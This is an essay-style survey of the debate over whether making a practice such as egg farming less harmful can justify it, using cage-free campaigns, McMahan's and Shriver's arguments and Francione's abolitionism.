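# Reducing Harm or Abolishing It: Can Making a Practice Less Harmful Justify It?

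## What is in dispute

People who think a practice is wrong can try to end it or try to make it less harmful, and they often disagree about which to do. This disagreement arose in campaigns against slavery, capital punishment and experiments on animals, and much of the recent argument concerns farm animals. A practice here means a continuing, organised activity that harms someone, such as egg farming, hunting or capital punishment. A welfare reform makes a practice less harmful while letting it continue. Abolition ends the practice altogether, either at once or in stages. Defenders of a practice also have a stake in the disagreement, since they often cite its reforms as a reason to keep it.

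### A pledge from an egg company

In October 2017 The Humane League UK, an animal charity, began a campaign against Noble Foods, Britain's biggest egg producer. Noble sold free-range eggs as The Happy Egg Co while keeping 4.3 million other hens in cages. Over the next six months, according to The Humane League UK's *New progress as leading UK egg producer agrees to end cages*, volunteers caged themselves under supermarket trolleys, dressed as zombie chickens at Halloween, brought the company coal at Christmas and occupied the space outside its London office. More than 75,000 people signed a petition, as Farmers Weekly reported in *Noble Foods to end colony egg farming*, and covert filming at a Dorset farm led to two sheds losing their quality accreditation. In March 2018 Noble promised that all its eggs would be cage-free by 2025. The company attributed the decision to months of planning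 and did not mention the protests.

Cage-free farmers keep hens in barns without cages, often indoors and in large flocks. Under the definition in The Humane League's *Cage-Free Is the New Standard*, a company can also meet a cage-free pledge with free-range or organic eggs. Noble agreed to give up "colony" cages, which hold up to 80 birds and have nest boxes and scratching areas. Egg farmers had switched to these in 2012 from smaller battery cages, which held six birds each. By 2020 Noble had converted one of its large colony units to a barn. Compassion in World Farming (2020), a welfare charity that had worked with Noble, Tesco and the industry's trade council on a new standard for barns, gave Noble a Good Egg Award. It also urged other firms to tell their customers about their cage-free commitments.

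PETA, an American animal-rights group, and five members of the public complained to the Advertising Standards Authority that "Free Range and Happy", the slogan of Noble's free-range brand, was misleading (*Noble Foods Ltd*). Viva!, a vegan charity, investigated the egg industry undercover, and its *Happy Egg Company* describes what it found as one of "the biggest UK consumer deceits".

Opponents of egg farming disagreed about whether to celebrate such pledges. The Humane League UK called Noble's pledge a "landmark victory", but warned in the same notice that hens outside cages still suffer. Animal Equality's *The UK's biggest egg producer Noble Foods commits to go 100% cage-free* (2018) welcomed the pledge and then asked readers not to eat eggs. When McDonald's made a similar announcement in 2015, the philosopher Peter Singer said that it might be the biggest victory yet. Gary Francione,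 a law professor at Rutgers University who opposes all use of animals, attacked Singer's statement in *The Problem* (2015), an essay on his own website, The Abolitionist Approach. The dispute resumed in the spring of 2026 over Hannaford, an American supermarket chain whose parent company had postponed a 2025 deadline to 2032. The parent company agreed with campaigners to publish its progress and to put up signs in the egg aisles pointing out the cage-free cartons. Two members of a group that campaigns for chickens replied that "cage-free is not liberation" in United Poultry Concerns' *Cage-Free Commitment*.

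### Four claims about the barn

These disputes involve at least four claims, and people often argue for one and think they have established another.

- The improvement claim: the barn is better for the hens than the cage.
- The acceptability claim: keeping hens in the barn is morally acceptable.
- The implication claim: to ask for the barn is to say, or to imply, that the barn is acceptable.
- The campaign claim: asking for the barn is the right thing for an opponent of egg farming to do.

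None of them follows from the one before it. Many campaigners accept the improvement claim but not the later ones. The Humane League's *Affordable cage-free eggs in 2026* describes the change for hens as "Not perfect. Just better than before." Vox's *The real reason all of your eggs still aren’t cage-free* (2026) calls cage-free farming a major improvement on permanent caging, but adds that investigators have found cruel conditions on cage-free farms too. Someone can believe that a barn hen has a better life than a caged one and also that nobody should keep either.

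A shopper can be content with barn eggs, and so accept the acceptability claim, while denying that the people who campaign against cages have said barn eggs are fine. In its notice, Animal Equality praises Noble for giving up cages and recommends giving up eggs. Nothing in the notice suggests that Animal Equality shares the shopper's contentment. Viva! (2026) announced a similar campaign, which would show the public a life-size colony cage and footage of suffering under every method of production, and ask people both to lobby their MP and to change what they eat.

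Francione accepts the implication claim and rejects the campaign claim. He argues in The Abolitionist Approach's *Welfare Reform Campaigns, Single-Issue Campaigns, and Animal Exploitation* that the whole point of a campaign for "enriched" cages is to present eggs from those cages as morally defensible, and so the campaign promotes the exploitation of animals. He grants in The Abolitionist Approach's *Animal Welfare Regulation, “Happy Exploitation,” and Speciesism* that it is better to torture less than more, but says that a campaign for more humane torture would still be wrong. His conclusion also requires the premise that an opponent should not send such a message, whatever it achieves. A person who rejected that premise could agree that the campaign makes barn eggs look better than they are, and still run it for the sake of the hens now in cages.

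Some critics also doubt that the supposedly less harmful practice is much of an improvement. According to PETA's *The Failure of Cage-Free Housing Systems to Reduce Overall Hen Suffering* (2026), the move out of cages has brought hens only minimal gains, and in some cases worse problems than before. Dorf on Law's *The Perfect, The Good, and The Truth in Animal Cruelty* (2009) similarly denied that cage-free eggs were even an imperfect good. The figures on hens are in dispute. PETA's president, Tracy Reiman, nevertheless hoped in *Letter to Judge Scarsi* (2026) that Proposition 12, California's cage-free law, would stand, but only because its fall could damage other protections that she considers truly humane.

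### Improvement and justification

Someone who calls the barn better is comparing two ways of keeping hens. To justify the barn, they must also consider not keeping hens, and show that there is good enough reason to keep them that way, given what it does to them. Similarly, a burglar who used to empty whole houses and now takes only the jewellery has improved, but he still has no right to take it.

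Suppose that living in a colony cage does a hen 10 units of harm, living in a barn does 6, and the purposes of egg farming could justify at most 2. Moving hens to barns would then be a large improvement, but the harm would still be three times the limit. If living in a barn did only 1 unit of harm, the move would justify the farm as well as improve it. Making a practice less harmful can therefore help justify it, but only to the extent that the objection to the practice is about how much harm it does.

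Some objections concern killing and ownership rather than suffering. A hen's pain can be shorter or milder, but being killed or being someone's property does not seem to come in degrees in the same way. Hens on cage-free farms are still killed and owned. Francione points out in The Abolitionist Approach's *A “Bright Spot”?* that half of the chicks, the males, still go alive into an industrial grinder. According to United Poultry Concerns, egg producers gas or electrocute hens they no longer want. The group's deeper complaint is that chickens are not commodities or inventory, and extra floor space does not answer it.

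Killing and ownership may not come in degrees, but this is uncertain. A farm that kills fewer hens, or kills them later, does seem to do less wrong, and a law against cages takes away some of what ownership used to allow. Still, a person who thinks it wrong to kill a healthy hen because her laying has slowed will probably think it wrong even if the hen has had a pleasant life. Someone who thinks that only suffering matters might have no objection if the hen's life was pleasant and her death painless.

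### Terms that recur

The remaining wrong is anything, such as killing or ownership, that is still wrong with a practice after a reform has reduced the suffering involved. People who object to grinding male chicks would count that killing as part of the remaining wrong of even the best-run barn.

When people call a practice less harmful, they are comparing it with an alternative, the baseline. The colony cage was the higher-welfare option in 2012, when it was compared with the battery cage. In 2018 the baseline was the barn, and the colony cage was considered the cruel option.

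Total harm is the number of victims multiplied by the average harm to each. With the invented numbers above, a company that moves from cages to barns lowers total harm only if it needs fewer than 1,667 barn hens to lay the eggs that 1,000 caged hens laid. Beyond Cage Free (2026), an open letter urging donors to move their money from cage-free campaigns to plant-based food, contends that cage-free farms need more hens to produce the same number of eggs.

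A reform entrenches a practice when it makes the practice last longer or seem more acceptable. A farmer with a new barn and a long contract for its eggs has a reason to stay in business that a farmer with worn-out cages may lack. Shoppers can also contribute to entrenchment. In PETA's *Bit of a Shocker* (2026), Reiman accuses the industry of using cage-free marketing to keep people buying eggs they would otherwise avoid.

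Complicity is sharing responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits. If barn farming is wrong, Compassion in World Farming may be partly to blame for what happens to hens in barns that meet the standard it helped develop.

### Three positions

The humane-use view is that a practice is justified once its harm is low enough. In *The problems of animal welfare and the importance of vegan education*, Francione describes this as conventional wisdom about animals in most Western countries. Someone who applies this view to eggs objects to farms that treat hens too harshly, but not to egg farming itself.

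Abolitionists believe that the practice is wrong however gently people carry it out, and that its opponents should not campaign for gentler versions. Francione, the best-known defender of this view about animals, thinks opponents should persuade people to become vegan instead.

The reform-without-endorsement view is that people may campaign for a less harmful version of a practice they still consider wrong. Robert Garner, a political theorist at the University of Leicester, has argued that doing so is consistent in the case of animals. Francione calls the animal-rights form of the view "new welfarism".

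An abolitionist and a reformer of this last sort can agree that the barn is better than the cage and that neither is acceptable. They disagree about the campaign claim. The reformer also needs a position on the implication claim, because if asking for barns amounts to calling them acceptable, the reformer is saying something they believe is false.

The three positions differ on whether saying "use barns, not cages" logically commits a person to granting that farmers may use barns. They also differ on the choice of baseline. Egg producers like to compare barns with cages, while Francione compares them with a world in which nobody farms hens. They differ too on how to total the harm, and whether a gain for each hen can make up for an increase in the number of hens. People who would never keep a hen disagree about whether helping a company to treat its hens less badly makes them complicit in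 what it continues to do.

The last question, what reform leads to, depends more on evidence than the others do. Animal Equality calls the end of cages an important step towards stronger reforms. The Abolitionist Approach has published the opposite prediction, that praise for cage-free eggs only makes the public feel better about consuming animals. Both sides now have substantial reforms to cite. Vox reported in March 2026 that nearly half of all eggs in the United States come from cage-free farms, up from a few percent in the early 2000s. Harvey (2026) reports in *EU pushes ahead with plan to ban caged hen egg farming* that the European Union plans to ban caged hens altogether.

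## The case that a humane practice is a justified one

Francione may be right that the humane-use view is conventional wisdom about animals, but there is also a serious argument for it. It starts from the claim that farming animals is wrong only because they suffer. Farmers can reduce the suffering until the animals have lives worth living, in which the good outweighs the bad, and the animals would not have had those lives if nobody had farmed them. A good enough farm therefore seems to wrong no one, because the animals benefit from living and people get food.

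The argument depends heavily on the claim that farmed hens would not otherwise exist. Killing a healthy hen looks like a harm compared with letting her live, but raising her humanely and then killing her looks more like a benefit to her if she would otherwise never have hatched. Francione uses the same baseline, a world in which nobody farms hens, and thinks we should aim for that world. The defender of humane farming replies that such a world would have hardly any hens.

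### The pig's interest in bacon

Leslie Stephen, a Victorian critic and writer on ethics, made the claim about existence in *Social Rights and Duties*: "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon." He added that pigs would not exist in a wholly Jewish world. The philosopher D. G. Ritchie asked whether a vegetarian world would contain any sheep or cattle, well cared for and safe from starvation. In *The Philosopher and the Pig* (1896), Henry Salt, an English campaigner for vegetarianism, challenged both men to defend or withdraw these remarks.

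Salt wrote a reply in the pig's voice. The pig objected that nobody had asked whether it wanted to be born, that it had never agreed to be butchered in exchange for its life, and that it had lived in filth. A farmer can fix the filth by building a better sty, but the point about birth is harder to meet. Salt returned to it in "Logic of the Larder", an essay in *The Humanities of Diet* (1914), and again in *A Metaphysic of the Larder* (1923). The title of the 1914 essay became the usual name for Stephen's argument. A pig that does not exist has no interest in being created, so nobody does it a favour by creating it. Saying that it gains by existing means comparing its life with a state about which, Salt held, "we can predicate nothing". Once the pig exists it has interests, and the farmer cannot claim its gratitude, or its body, in return for its birth. A review in The New York Review of Books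 credits Salt with the first serious discussion of what philosophers now call the replaceability argument, which holds that killing a contented animal is acceptable if another contented animal takes its place.

Salt also thought that the argument could justify almost any treatment. In a House of Commons debate on pigeon-shooting in 1883, Sir Herbert Maxwell had said that a "blue rock" pigeon would rather live and be shot at than not live at all. W. E. Forster replied that the House had to consider a blue rock in existence, not one before existence. Fox-hunters made Maxwell's argument about foxes, and experimenters made it about the guinea-pigs they bred. Salt's conclusion is too strong, since the careful version of the argument requires a life worth living and so rules out the worst farms. But it would still excuse a farmer who kept a very happy hen and then tormented her for fun, stopping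 just before the bad in her life outweighed the good, because the farm would have given her a life worth living.

If breeding animals for food does them good, then people who replaced meat with something else would be doing a very bad thing, because billions of animals would miss their chance to live. The Prindle Institute (2022), an ethics centre, points out this awkward implication. Salt had already made fun of it in *The Cry of the Might Have Been*, a poem in which unborn pigs reproach vegetarians for denying them the chance to become pork. It is also unclear whether less farming would mean fewer animals. According to *Logic of the larder*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a vegan diet may increase the number of wild animals, and whether that counts for or against farming depends on whether their lives are good.

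### McMahan's humane farm

In *Eating animals the nice way* (2008), the philosopher Jeff McMahan gives the defender a better version of the argument and then rejects it. The paper is about "benign carnivorism", the practice of rearing animals humanely and killing them painlessly for food. McMahan stipulates that the animals eat well, follow their instincts, are safe from predators and live for a considerable part of their natural span. New animals with equally good lives replace the ones that people eat. These conditions rule out cruelty and any decline in the number of good lives, so the remaining issue is the killing of an animal that could have gone on living.

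McMahan agrees with Salt that existing cannot be better for an animal than never existing, since "better" compares two states and there is no animal in one of them. By the same logic, existence cannot be worse for an animal, even one in unrelieved agony. But a life of agony can still be bad for an animal, and a contented life good for it, because "good" and "bad" do not require a comparison. So the defender can avoid Salt's objection by claiming that benign farming is good for animals, taking the life and the death together, rather than that it makes them better off.

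Few people would accept the same reasoning about people. McMahan imagines a society with a strict limit on births and a shortage of donor organs. It allows some extra births on condition that doctors painlessly kill those people at fifty and transplant their organs. They would have good lives that they would not otherwise have had, but the practice would clearly be wrong. McMahan argues that this is because persons have a right not to be killed, however they came to exist. He doubts that animals have the same right, because most people would let surgeons painlessly kill a chimpanzee, but not a third child, to save two five-year-olds with the organs. If he is right, an objection to benign farming has to be based on the animals' interests.

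He considers an animal's interest in staying alive weaker than a person's because its future holds fewer kinds of good, without achievement or deep friendship, and because it has little awareness of that future or connection to it. But the interest is real. People put their pets through painful treatment to give them more years of life, which would make no sense if only suffering mattered. If avoiding suffering mattered far more than living, the kindest course would be to kill every animal painlessly before it suffered.

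McMahan weighs this interest against the interest of twenty people in one meal each. They gain the difference in pleasure between eating meat and eating a plant-based meal prepared with equal care, for the few minutes they spend tasting it. The animal loses several years of life, with several meals a day, and anyone who has lived with a dog knows how much animals can enjoy eating. McMahan finds it very hard to believe that the diners' interests could outweigh the animal's.

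The result is less secure for large animals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an animal has three years left and would spend 45 minutes a day enjoying its food. Killing it takes away about 820 hours of pleasure, or 82 hours after a discount of nine tenths for its weak connection to its future. Twenty people tasting meat for five minutes each have less than two hours of pleasure. A steer can supply a thousand meals, however, and a thousand people have about 83 hours, which could justify the killing if they would get no pleasure from another dinner. If they would enjoy another dinner almost as much, so that only a tenth of their pleasure depends on the food being meat, they gain about eight hours, far less than the steer loses. McMahan's conclusion therefore depends on his judgement that the difference between the meals is slight. A person with no decent alternative to meat would have a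 much better case.

The defender will say that this calculation ignores the good that the farm has already done for the animal. McMahan thinks that earlier good is irrelevant when the farmer is about to kill. Parents give their children life, but they may not kill them. The animals also had no interest in the farm being set up, since animals have no interests before they exist. There might be a reason to create happy animals that does not depend on anyone's interests, but people do not usually think they must have a child merely because the child would be happy. They do think it wrong to create a child whose life would be miserable, and McMahan admits that he knows of no satisfactory explanation for the difference.

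A defender might also ask what else the farmer could do with the animals, since most would starve or be killed by predators in the wild. McMahan answers that someone who creates a dependent creature for their own purposes takes on a duty to look after it, and should not breed it if they won't do so.

A more difficult reply is that McMahan should judge the whole practice, since without the killing no contented animals would be bred. He compares the practice to nuclear deterrence. It might be right to threaten retaliation to prevent an attack, but if the attack came anyway, it would be wrong to annihilate the other country when that would achieve nothing. The comparison is not exact, because slaughter benefits the people who eat the meat, but it does show that an act can be wrong even when it is part of a good policy. That is enough for McMahan's argument if his comparison of interests is sound.

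McMahan then changes the case by supposing that breeders could create animals genetically programmed to die in good health at the age when their meat tastes best. The farmer would keep them content and collect their bodies after they died. These animals would die as young as the others, but nobody would kill them, and none of them could have lived longer. McMahan finds it hard to see what would be wrong with such a farm.

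Even so, McMahan has doubts about it. Most people would reject a scheme to create human beings programmed to die at fifty so that others could have their organs, but he cannot find a fully satisfactory reason for rejecting it. These people do not seem to have a right to live beyond fifty, since it would not be wrong to have a child with a genetic defect that caused death at that age. The inequality between them and everyone else seems too weak an objection to explain how wrong the scheme appears. The objection that the scheme uses people might not apply if only willing donors gave their organs. Whatever the right explanation is, it might apply to the animals as well. McMahan concludes that the only benign farming possible now is unjustifiable, but that farming animals programmed to die might be permissible.

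### Animals that do not suffer

While McMahan removed the killing, another philosopher, Adam Shriver, proposed removing the suffering from factory farms. Shriver's *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock* (2009) relies on a distinction between sensing pain and minding it. Patients with damage to the anterior cingulate, a brain region, report that they still feel pain but no longer find it unpleasant, and patients on morphine report something similar. Rats given painful stimulation in a dark chamber come to prefer a light one. Rats with damage to the same region still pull their paws away from the stimulus but don't develop that preference.

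Shriver thought breeders might produce this condition genetically. Researchers had created mice without AC1 and AC8, two enzymes active in the anterior cingulate. The mice reacted normally to a hot surface, but after an injection of formalin, an irritant, they licked the injected paw much less than usual over the following hours. Another team created mice without the protein P311, which responded normally to heat and pressure but did not learn to avoid a place associated with formalin. From these results Shriver argued that if too few people will give up meat, and people would accept meat from such animals, farmers ought to replace their livestock with them. He acknowledged that the changes might not work in pigs or cows and might leave fear and depression intact, and that handlers who believed the animals could not suffer might treat them more roughly.

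Shriver wrote that in an ideal world people would stop eating factory-farmed meat, and that cultured meat would be preferable to his own proposal. He did not say that his proposal would justify factory farming. To those who believe that farming violates animals' rights, he replied that a farm that violates rights is better than one that also causes suffering. His reply supports the improvement claim but leaves the acceptability claim open. Removing an animal's suffering does not give it a life worth living, because a pig that stands in a crate, minding nothing and enjoying nothing, has nothing good in its life.

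Practical Ethics' *Anaesthe-steak™*, a post on an Oxford University blog, notes that many people find the idea of such animals disturbing. Paul Thompson, a philosopher who works on agriculture, called the same difficulty the "blind chicken problem" in 2008. Blind chickens may fare better than sighted ones in crowded sheds, so a breeder who cares about welfare has a reason to produce them. Most people think this would be wrong. Thompson found that mainstream theories of what people owe to animals could support such breeding, while attempts to defend the contrary intuition repeatedly relied on fallacies or assumed their own conclusions.

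These cases divide people according to what they count as a wrong.

| Case | Remaining wrong if only suffering counts | If lost life counts too | If use or domination counts as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contented animal, killed young without pain | None | The years it loses | Those years and the use |
| Contented animal, programmed to die young | None | None | The use and the programming |
| Crated pig that does not mind pain, or blind hen in a crowded shed | Any fear, boredom or distress it still feels | That, and any good its future would have held | All of that, and altering the animal to suit the farm |

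*Painless Meat and Anthropomorphic Objections* (2009), a philosopher's blog post, takes the view in the suffering column. It responds to the objection that livestock without pain would injure themselves. It argues that injury matters to human beings because it interferes with their plans, whereas an animal's well-being most plausibly consists of how it feels, and that death is not bad for such animals. Someone who holds this view can still oppose a painless factory farm for its effects on others. *Livestock Without Pain* (2009), in The Rumpus, reports that Singer responded to Shriver that cruelty is hardly the industry's only flaw, and it mentions the industry's environmental damage. But the blog post's view also implies that an owner who has a healthy dog painlessly killed and gets an equally happy puppy has done the dog no wrong. Few dog owners would agree, as their spending on vets suggests.

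If lost life counts as a harm, then the better the farm, the more each animal loses when the farmer kills it. A hen in a miserable cage may have no good years to lose, while a hen on a good pasture has several. The pasture is still better for the hen. But if killing her was already wrong, improving her life makes that wrong larger. The farmer could reduce it by letting her live longer.

People who think breeding blind hens is wrong however the hens feel, or who object to the programmed herd, need an account based on use or domination. Shriver cites the philosopher Tom Regan, who held that all sentient animals have a right to respectful treatment and that people wrong them by treating them as mere things, even if this causes no pain. In *Have Animals Rights?*, Salt denied that the amount of "agreeable sensation" in an animal's life measures its worth, and thought that the animal should live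 its own natural life. Francione's objection to animals' status as property is another such account. These ideas explain what seems wrong with fitting the bird to the shed better than they explain who is worse off. The blind hen could not have hatched with sight, because a breeder who wanted sighted hens would have produced different hens. The objection must therefore be to what the breeder does to her, or to the attitude behind it, even if she loses nothing. The objection also applies well beyond the laboratory. Shriver quotes Singer and the writer Jim Mason on turkeys with breasts so large that they can reproduce only by artificial insemination.

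Of the three accounts, lost life has the best support because it explains a judgement that most people already make about their own pets. It is enough to defeat the humane-use view as applied to killing young animals for a slightly better meal. But it does not apply to a farm that lets its hens die of old age, or to a herd like McMahan's. An opponent of those practices would have to rely on the more contested idea that using an animal can wrong it without harming it.

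### Labels and farms

Shoppers who accept the humane-use view seldom see the farm, so they rely on labels, but investigators have repeatedly filmed poor conditions on labelled farms. In February 2026 the campaign group Animal Justice Project released footage of injured and lame pigs from a farm certified by RSPCA Assured, the British animal charity's welfare scheme. The pigs were "outdoor bred", which meant, according to Animal Justice Project's *We found harrowing suffering inside this RSPCA Assured pig farm*, that they spent four weeks outdoors with their mothers and then sixteen weeks in sheds. RSPCA Assured replied in *Pig farm investigation* (2026) that the injured pigs were already being treated in a hospital pen and that some of the dark marks on them were ink. Alice Brough, a former pig-industry vet, thought that the farmer should have put the injured pigs down long before, as Newswav's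 *‘Outdoor-bred’ RSPCA Assured pigs found ‘suffering and lame’ in farm barns* reports. The label was accurate whoever is right about the injuries, but a shopper who took "outdoor bred" to mean that the pigs lived outdoors would have been mistaken.

The same group's footage of ten dairy farms appeared in November. The farms were in the assurance schemes of Arla, a dairy co-operative that supplies Tesco and Morrisons. Jenny Mace, an animal welfare specialist, counted more than 360 potential breaches in the footage, including 50 cases of lameness (Montague, 2026, *Udder disgrace at Morrisons*). Arla opened an urgent investigation (Case, 2026, *Arla launches probe into dairy welfare allegations*), and Tesco suspended the farms that supplied it. One of the ten farms, in Bedfordshire, said it was "devastated" and raised fears for safety (Roffe, 2026, *Carlton dairy farm "devastated" by inclusion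 in undercover animal welfare exposé*).

Arla's annual report had stated that 99.8 per cent of the farmers it audited had "no major mobility issues". The campaigners pointed out to Montague that a farm is counted as having a major issue only when more than 15 per cent of its cows are lame. A farm with 200 cows could therefore have 30 lame ones and still pass. The campaigners also pointed out that routine welfare audits take place once every three years.

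Other labels drew similar complaints. Viva!'s *Investigation* (2026) presents covert filming at an RSPCA Assured free-range egg farm as proof that free range is a fallacy. The Humane League UK's *Supermarkets* (2026) accuses shops of selling fast-growing chickens with painful burns as "higher welfare". In the United States, Farm Forward's *The Failures of Organic & Animal Welfare Certifications* (2025) describes widespread abuse and neglect at Alexandre Family Farm, a Californian dairy that was organic and Certified Humane. The same group's *When Transparency Wins* reports that the dairy had stopped displaying the Certified Humane mark by January 2026.

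Campaigners choose which farms to film and which scenes to publish, so their footage cannot show how common the abuses are, and Arla had not finished its investigation when these reports appeared. RSPCA Assured stresses in *Large-scale farming and animal welfare* (2026) that independent assessors check its farms and that improving a whole industry takes time. But an audit every three years is weak evidence that animals are treated well between audits. A report covered in FarmingUK's *Government told to replace 'farm fresh' claims with clear welfare labels* (2026) also found that many food labels make it hard for shoppers to tell how farmers reared the animals.

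A defender of the humane-use view can accept all of this, because a farm where lame cows go untreated does not meet the view's own condition. Such farms no more refute the principle than a fraudulent charity shows that giving to charity is wrong. The reply is sound, but it means that the principle alone cannot justify buying a particular carton of eggs. A shopper who relies on it needs good reason to think that the farm that produced the eggs meets the standard, and a certificate may not be enough.

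Meeting the standard would also be expensive. McMahan expected humane farming to make meat a luxury that only the rich could eat regularly. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, wants a worldwide ban on industrial animal farming by 2050 that would spare small farms where animals have space to roam. When the host in Greenberg's *Ambitious goals for reducing animal suffering* (2026) suggested that this would allow only the kind of farm pictured on egg cartons, Sebo agreed, "at least for now". Someone who held strictly to the humane-use view could support most of that ban.

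## The abolitionist case against welfare reform

Francione opposes even the small farms that Sebo's ban would allow. He believes every sentient being, meaning any being that has experiences, has a right not to be property, so he objects to a farmer owning a hen even if she has a whole meadow to live in.

Francione (1996), in *Animal Rights Theory and Utilitarianism*, takes the philosopher Henry Shue's idea of a "basic" human right and applies it to animals. A basic right is one that people need before they can enjoy any other. Physical security is the main one, since freedom of speech is worth little to someone whom anybody may kill. Francione argues that a person has at least some interests that others may not sacrifice just because the results would be good, but the law treats animals as things, which have no such interests. Making animals persons would not give them every human right,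 such as the vote, just as ending slavery did not settle what further rights former slaves should have. But people could no longer use animals merely as resources, and Francione thinks that this alone would end animal farming, animal experiments and rodeos.

Tom Regan reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. He used the term "subject of a life" for an animal with beliefs, desires, memories and a sense of its future. He argued that all such animals have equal inherent value and that nobody may use one merely to improve the overall result for others. In his view, better conditions cannot make that use right, so he demanded empty cages rather than larger ones and titled his 2004 book *Empty Cages*. However, his argument concerned mammals at least a year old, and the lawyer Steven Wise asked in *Thunder Without Rain* how it could support rights for birds. Francione's later work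 includes hens because it requires only sentience.

Francione also has an argument that does not rely on rights. In The Abolitionist Approach's *Abolitionist Animal Rights/Abolitionist Veganism* (2013), he starts from the common belief that it is wrong to cause unnecessary suffering and death, and that pleasure, amusement or convenience cannot make them necessary. Since people can be healthy on a vegan diet, he thinks these are the only reasons they have for eating animals. He considers 99 per cent of animal use frivolous in this way. He thinks the argument from rights is needed only for experiments aimed at curing serious illness.

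### Why the owner usually wins

Applying animal welfare law means weighing an animal's interest in not suffering against the human purpose the suffering serves. Francione thinks the human purpose nearly always wins, because the animal belongs to the person whose purpose it is. Sparing an animal from suffering costs money, and owners rarely spend it unless they benefit. Lawmakers trust owners to judge what their property is for. Francione compares a farmer to a car owner, who has no reason to smash her own car. Lawmakers likewise assume that farmers will harm animals no more than production requires.

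Anti-cruelty laws usually exempt "normal" or "customary" farming practices, and where they do not, judges tend to find those practices necessary. According to Francione's *Animals as Property* (1996), the law forbids only pain with no legitimate purpose, and any accepted use of animals counts as legitimate. On this account, a man who broke a hen's leg for fun would be guilty of cruelty, but a farmer whose hens broke bones in a standard cage would not.

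Francione concludes that reforms protect animals only as far as efficient use requires. His examples include the animal-handling guidelines that Temple Grandin, an animal scientist, wrote for the meat industry, which the American Meat Institute adopted and McDonald's endorsed. Perz (2006), defending Francione in *Anti-Speciesism*, explains that careless handling damages carcasses and injures workers, so the guidelines can pay for themselves.

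Reformers often reply that every social movement has advanced by steps. Francione answers that factory workers who won better conditions already had a right not to be killed by their employers, and that right was not under negotiation. He considers slaves, who had no such protection, the only fair comparison to animals.

Francione's argument is most convincing about reforms that save money. Cage bans are a harder case, because barn eggs generally cost more to produce. He replies that when a reform raises prices, it rarely raises them enough to put customers off, so the market survives. That may be true, but a reform can leave the market for eggs intact and still give hens something that efficient production did not require, at the farmer's expense.

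### Principle and practice

Francione draws two separate conclusions about welfare reform. The principled one is that if a use of animals cannot be justified, nobody should promote a more humane form of it. In *A Short Essay on the Meaning of “New Welfarism”* (The Abolitionist Approach, 2018), he adds that people would never promote a "humane" violation of fundamental human rights to win those rights.

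He concludes that in practice reforms do little for animals, make consumers more comfortable about using them, and so delay abolition. He and other critics often cite the 1985 amendments to the American Animal Welfare Act, which many animal-rights campaigners had welcomed. According to an article in The Vegan (1993), the committees reviewing experiments consisted almost entirely of other experimenters, who approved most of what they saw, and the biomedical industry used the Act for public relations. A few disappointing laws are too little historical evidence to show whether reforms in general have delayed abolition.

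The principled conclusion could be true even if the practical one were false. Suppose that a ban on cages halved the suffering of hens and brought the end of egg farming forward by ten years. Francione would be wrong about what reforms achieve, but he could still refuse to ask for barns, on the ground that nobody should ask for a better way of doing something indefensible. Luis Chiesa (2016), in *Animal Rights Unraveled*, finds the same independence in an American anti-slavery text of 1839. Its writer stated that abolitionists opposed slavery because it was wrong to own a human being, not because they supposed that slaves were unhappy or unkindly treated.

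That text shows that an objection to ownership need not depend on how owners behave, but not that its writer would have opposed a law against whipping. Francione's argument has a similar gap, because a right not to be property makes it wrong to own a hen but does not obviously make it wrong to ask her owner to give her more room. He tries to close it with a rule that campaigners may not sacrifice the fundamental interests of animals alive today in the hope of freeing others later. But if the barn is better for the hen than the cage, moving her there does not sacrifice her interests.

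Francione says that he would give a drink to a thirsty cow on her way to slaughter. But he thinks it wrong to press for a law requiring water for all such cows as a step towards ending animal farming. Wise, reviewing Francione's 1996 book *Rain Without Thunder*, imagined himself as a slave without enough food or water, and wrote that if someone proposed a law to provide them, "I would pray for its passage!" He thought it nonsense to say that such a law violated the slave's rights, or the cow's. In the book, Francione grants that cows have an interest in water, but argues that the law would help to legitimate owning them, and that new kinds of suffering appear in animal industries as soon as old ones are removed. These arguments do not show that the law wrongs the cow who gets the water. They depend on the message the law sends and on what happens afterwards, and the second is a practical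 matter.

### Fur and vegan education

Francione also rejects campaigns against single practices, even when they aim to end the practice. He thinks that in a society where most people see nothing wrong with using animals, a campaign against fur makes wool and leather look acceptable. He has seen people wearing wool at protests against fur, and says that people who protest against foie gras go on eating steak and chicken. Francione (1996) already criticised reformers for targeting fur while leaving wool and leather alone. He adds that after decades of such campaigns, people still buy plenty of fur and foie gras.

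Francione's point is that a campaigner who mentions only fur leaves unchallenged most people's belief that wool is fine. Singling out one wrong does not always excuse the others. A charity that fights malaria does not suggest that tuberculosis is harmless, because nobody needs persuading that tuberculosis is bad. A campaigner against fur could avoid the problem by condemning wool at the same protest. Francione seems to allow for this when he writes that such campaigns are a problem "particularly" where nobody clearly condemns all animal use, though his rule against them makes no exception.

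Francione recommends vegan education instead. He argues that farmers supply animal products because the public demands them, so the way to end animal farming is to change what people want. Advocates can do this without much money or a large organisation, by handing out vegan food at markets, distributing leaflets, teaching in schools, holding peaceful demonstrations and talking to their neighbours. He wants them to present veganism as a moral minimum, not as one option among several. He therefore rejects the common compromise of giving up meat but not eggs and milk, since he thinks egg and dairy farms cause at least as much suffering and death as meat farms.

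### Bans that an abolitionist could accept

In the 1990s Francione was more open to legislation. Singer had advised campaigners to support any law that reduced animals' suffering, and Francione objected that this gave them no reason to refuse a trivial concession. Suppose they protest against an experiment in which researchers burn animals for five minutes without anaesthetic, and the researchers offer to stop after four minutes and fifty-nine seconds. The animals would suffer slightly less, so by Singer's rule campaigners should support the offer. Singer could reply that they should accept the one-second reduction and keep asking for the rest, but his rule does not specify what they should ask for.

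*Rain Without Thunder* contains five conditions for a measure that an abolitionist could support:

- It must prohibit something, and not merely regulate how people do it.
- The prohibited activity must be part of what makes up the exploitative institution. Reducing the number of hens in a cage from four to three does not qualify.
- It must protect an interest that owners do not already need to protect in order to use the animal.
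- Nobody may override that interest because people would benefit.
- It must not replace the prohibited activity with another, supposedly more humane, form of exploitation.

Francione's example of an acceptable measure is a ban on using animals in drug-addiction experiments. The ban would end one kind of experiment completely. It would protect an interest that the research itself does not, because researchers studying addiction have no need to keep their animals free of it. It would apply whatever people might learn from the experiments, even if one promised a cure. The ban would be unacceptable only if its supporters offered a substitute, such as using rats instead of monkeys or running a different painful experiment.

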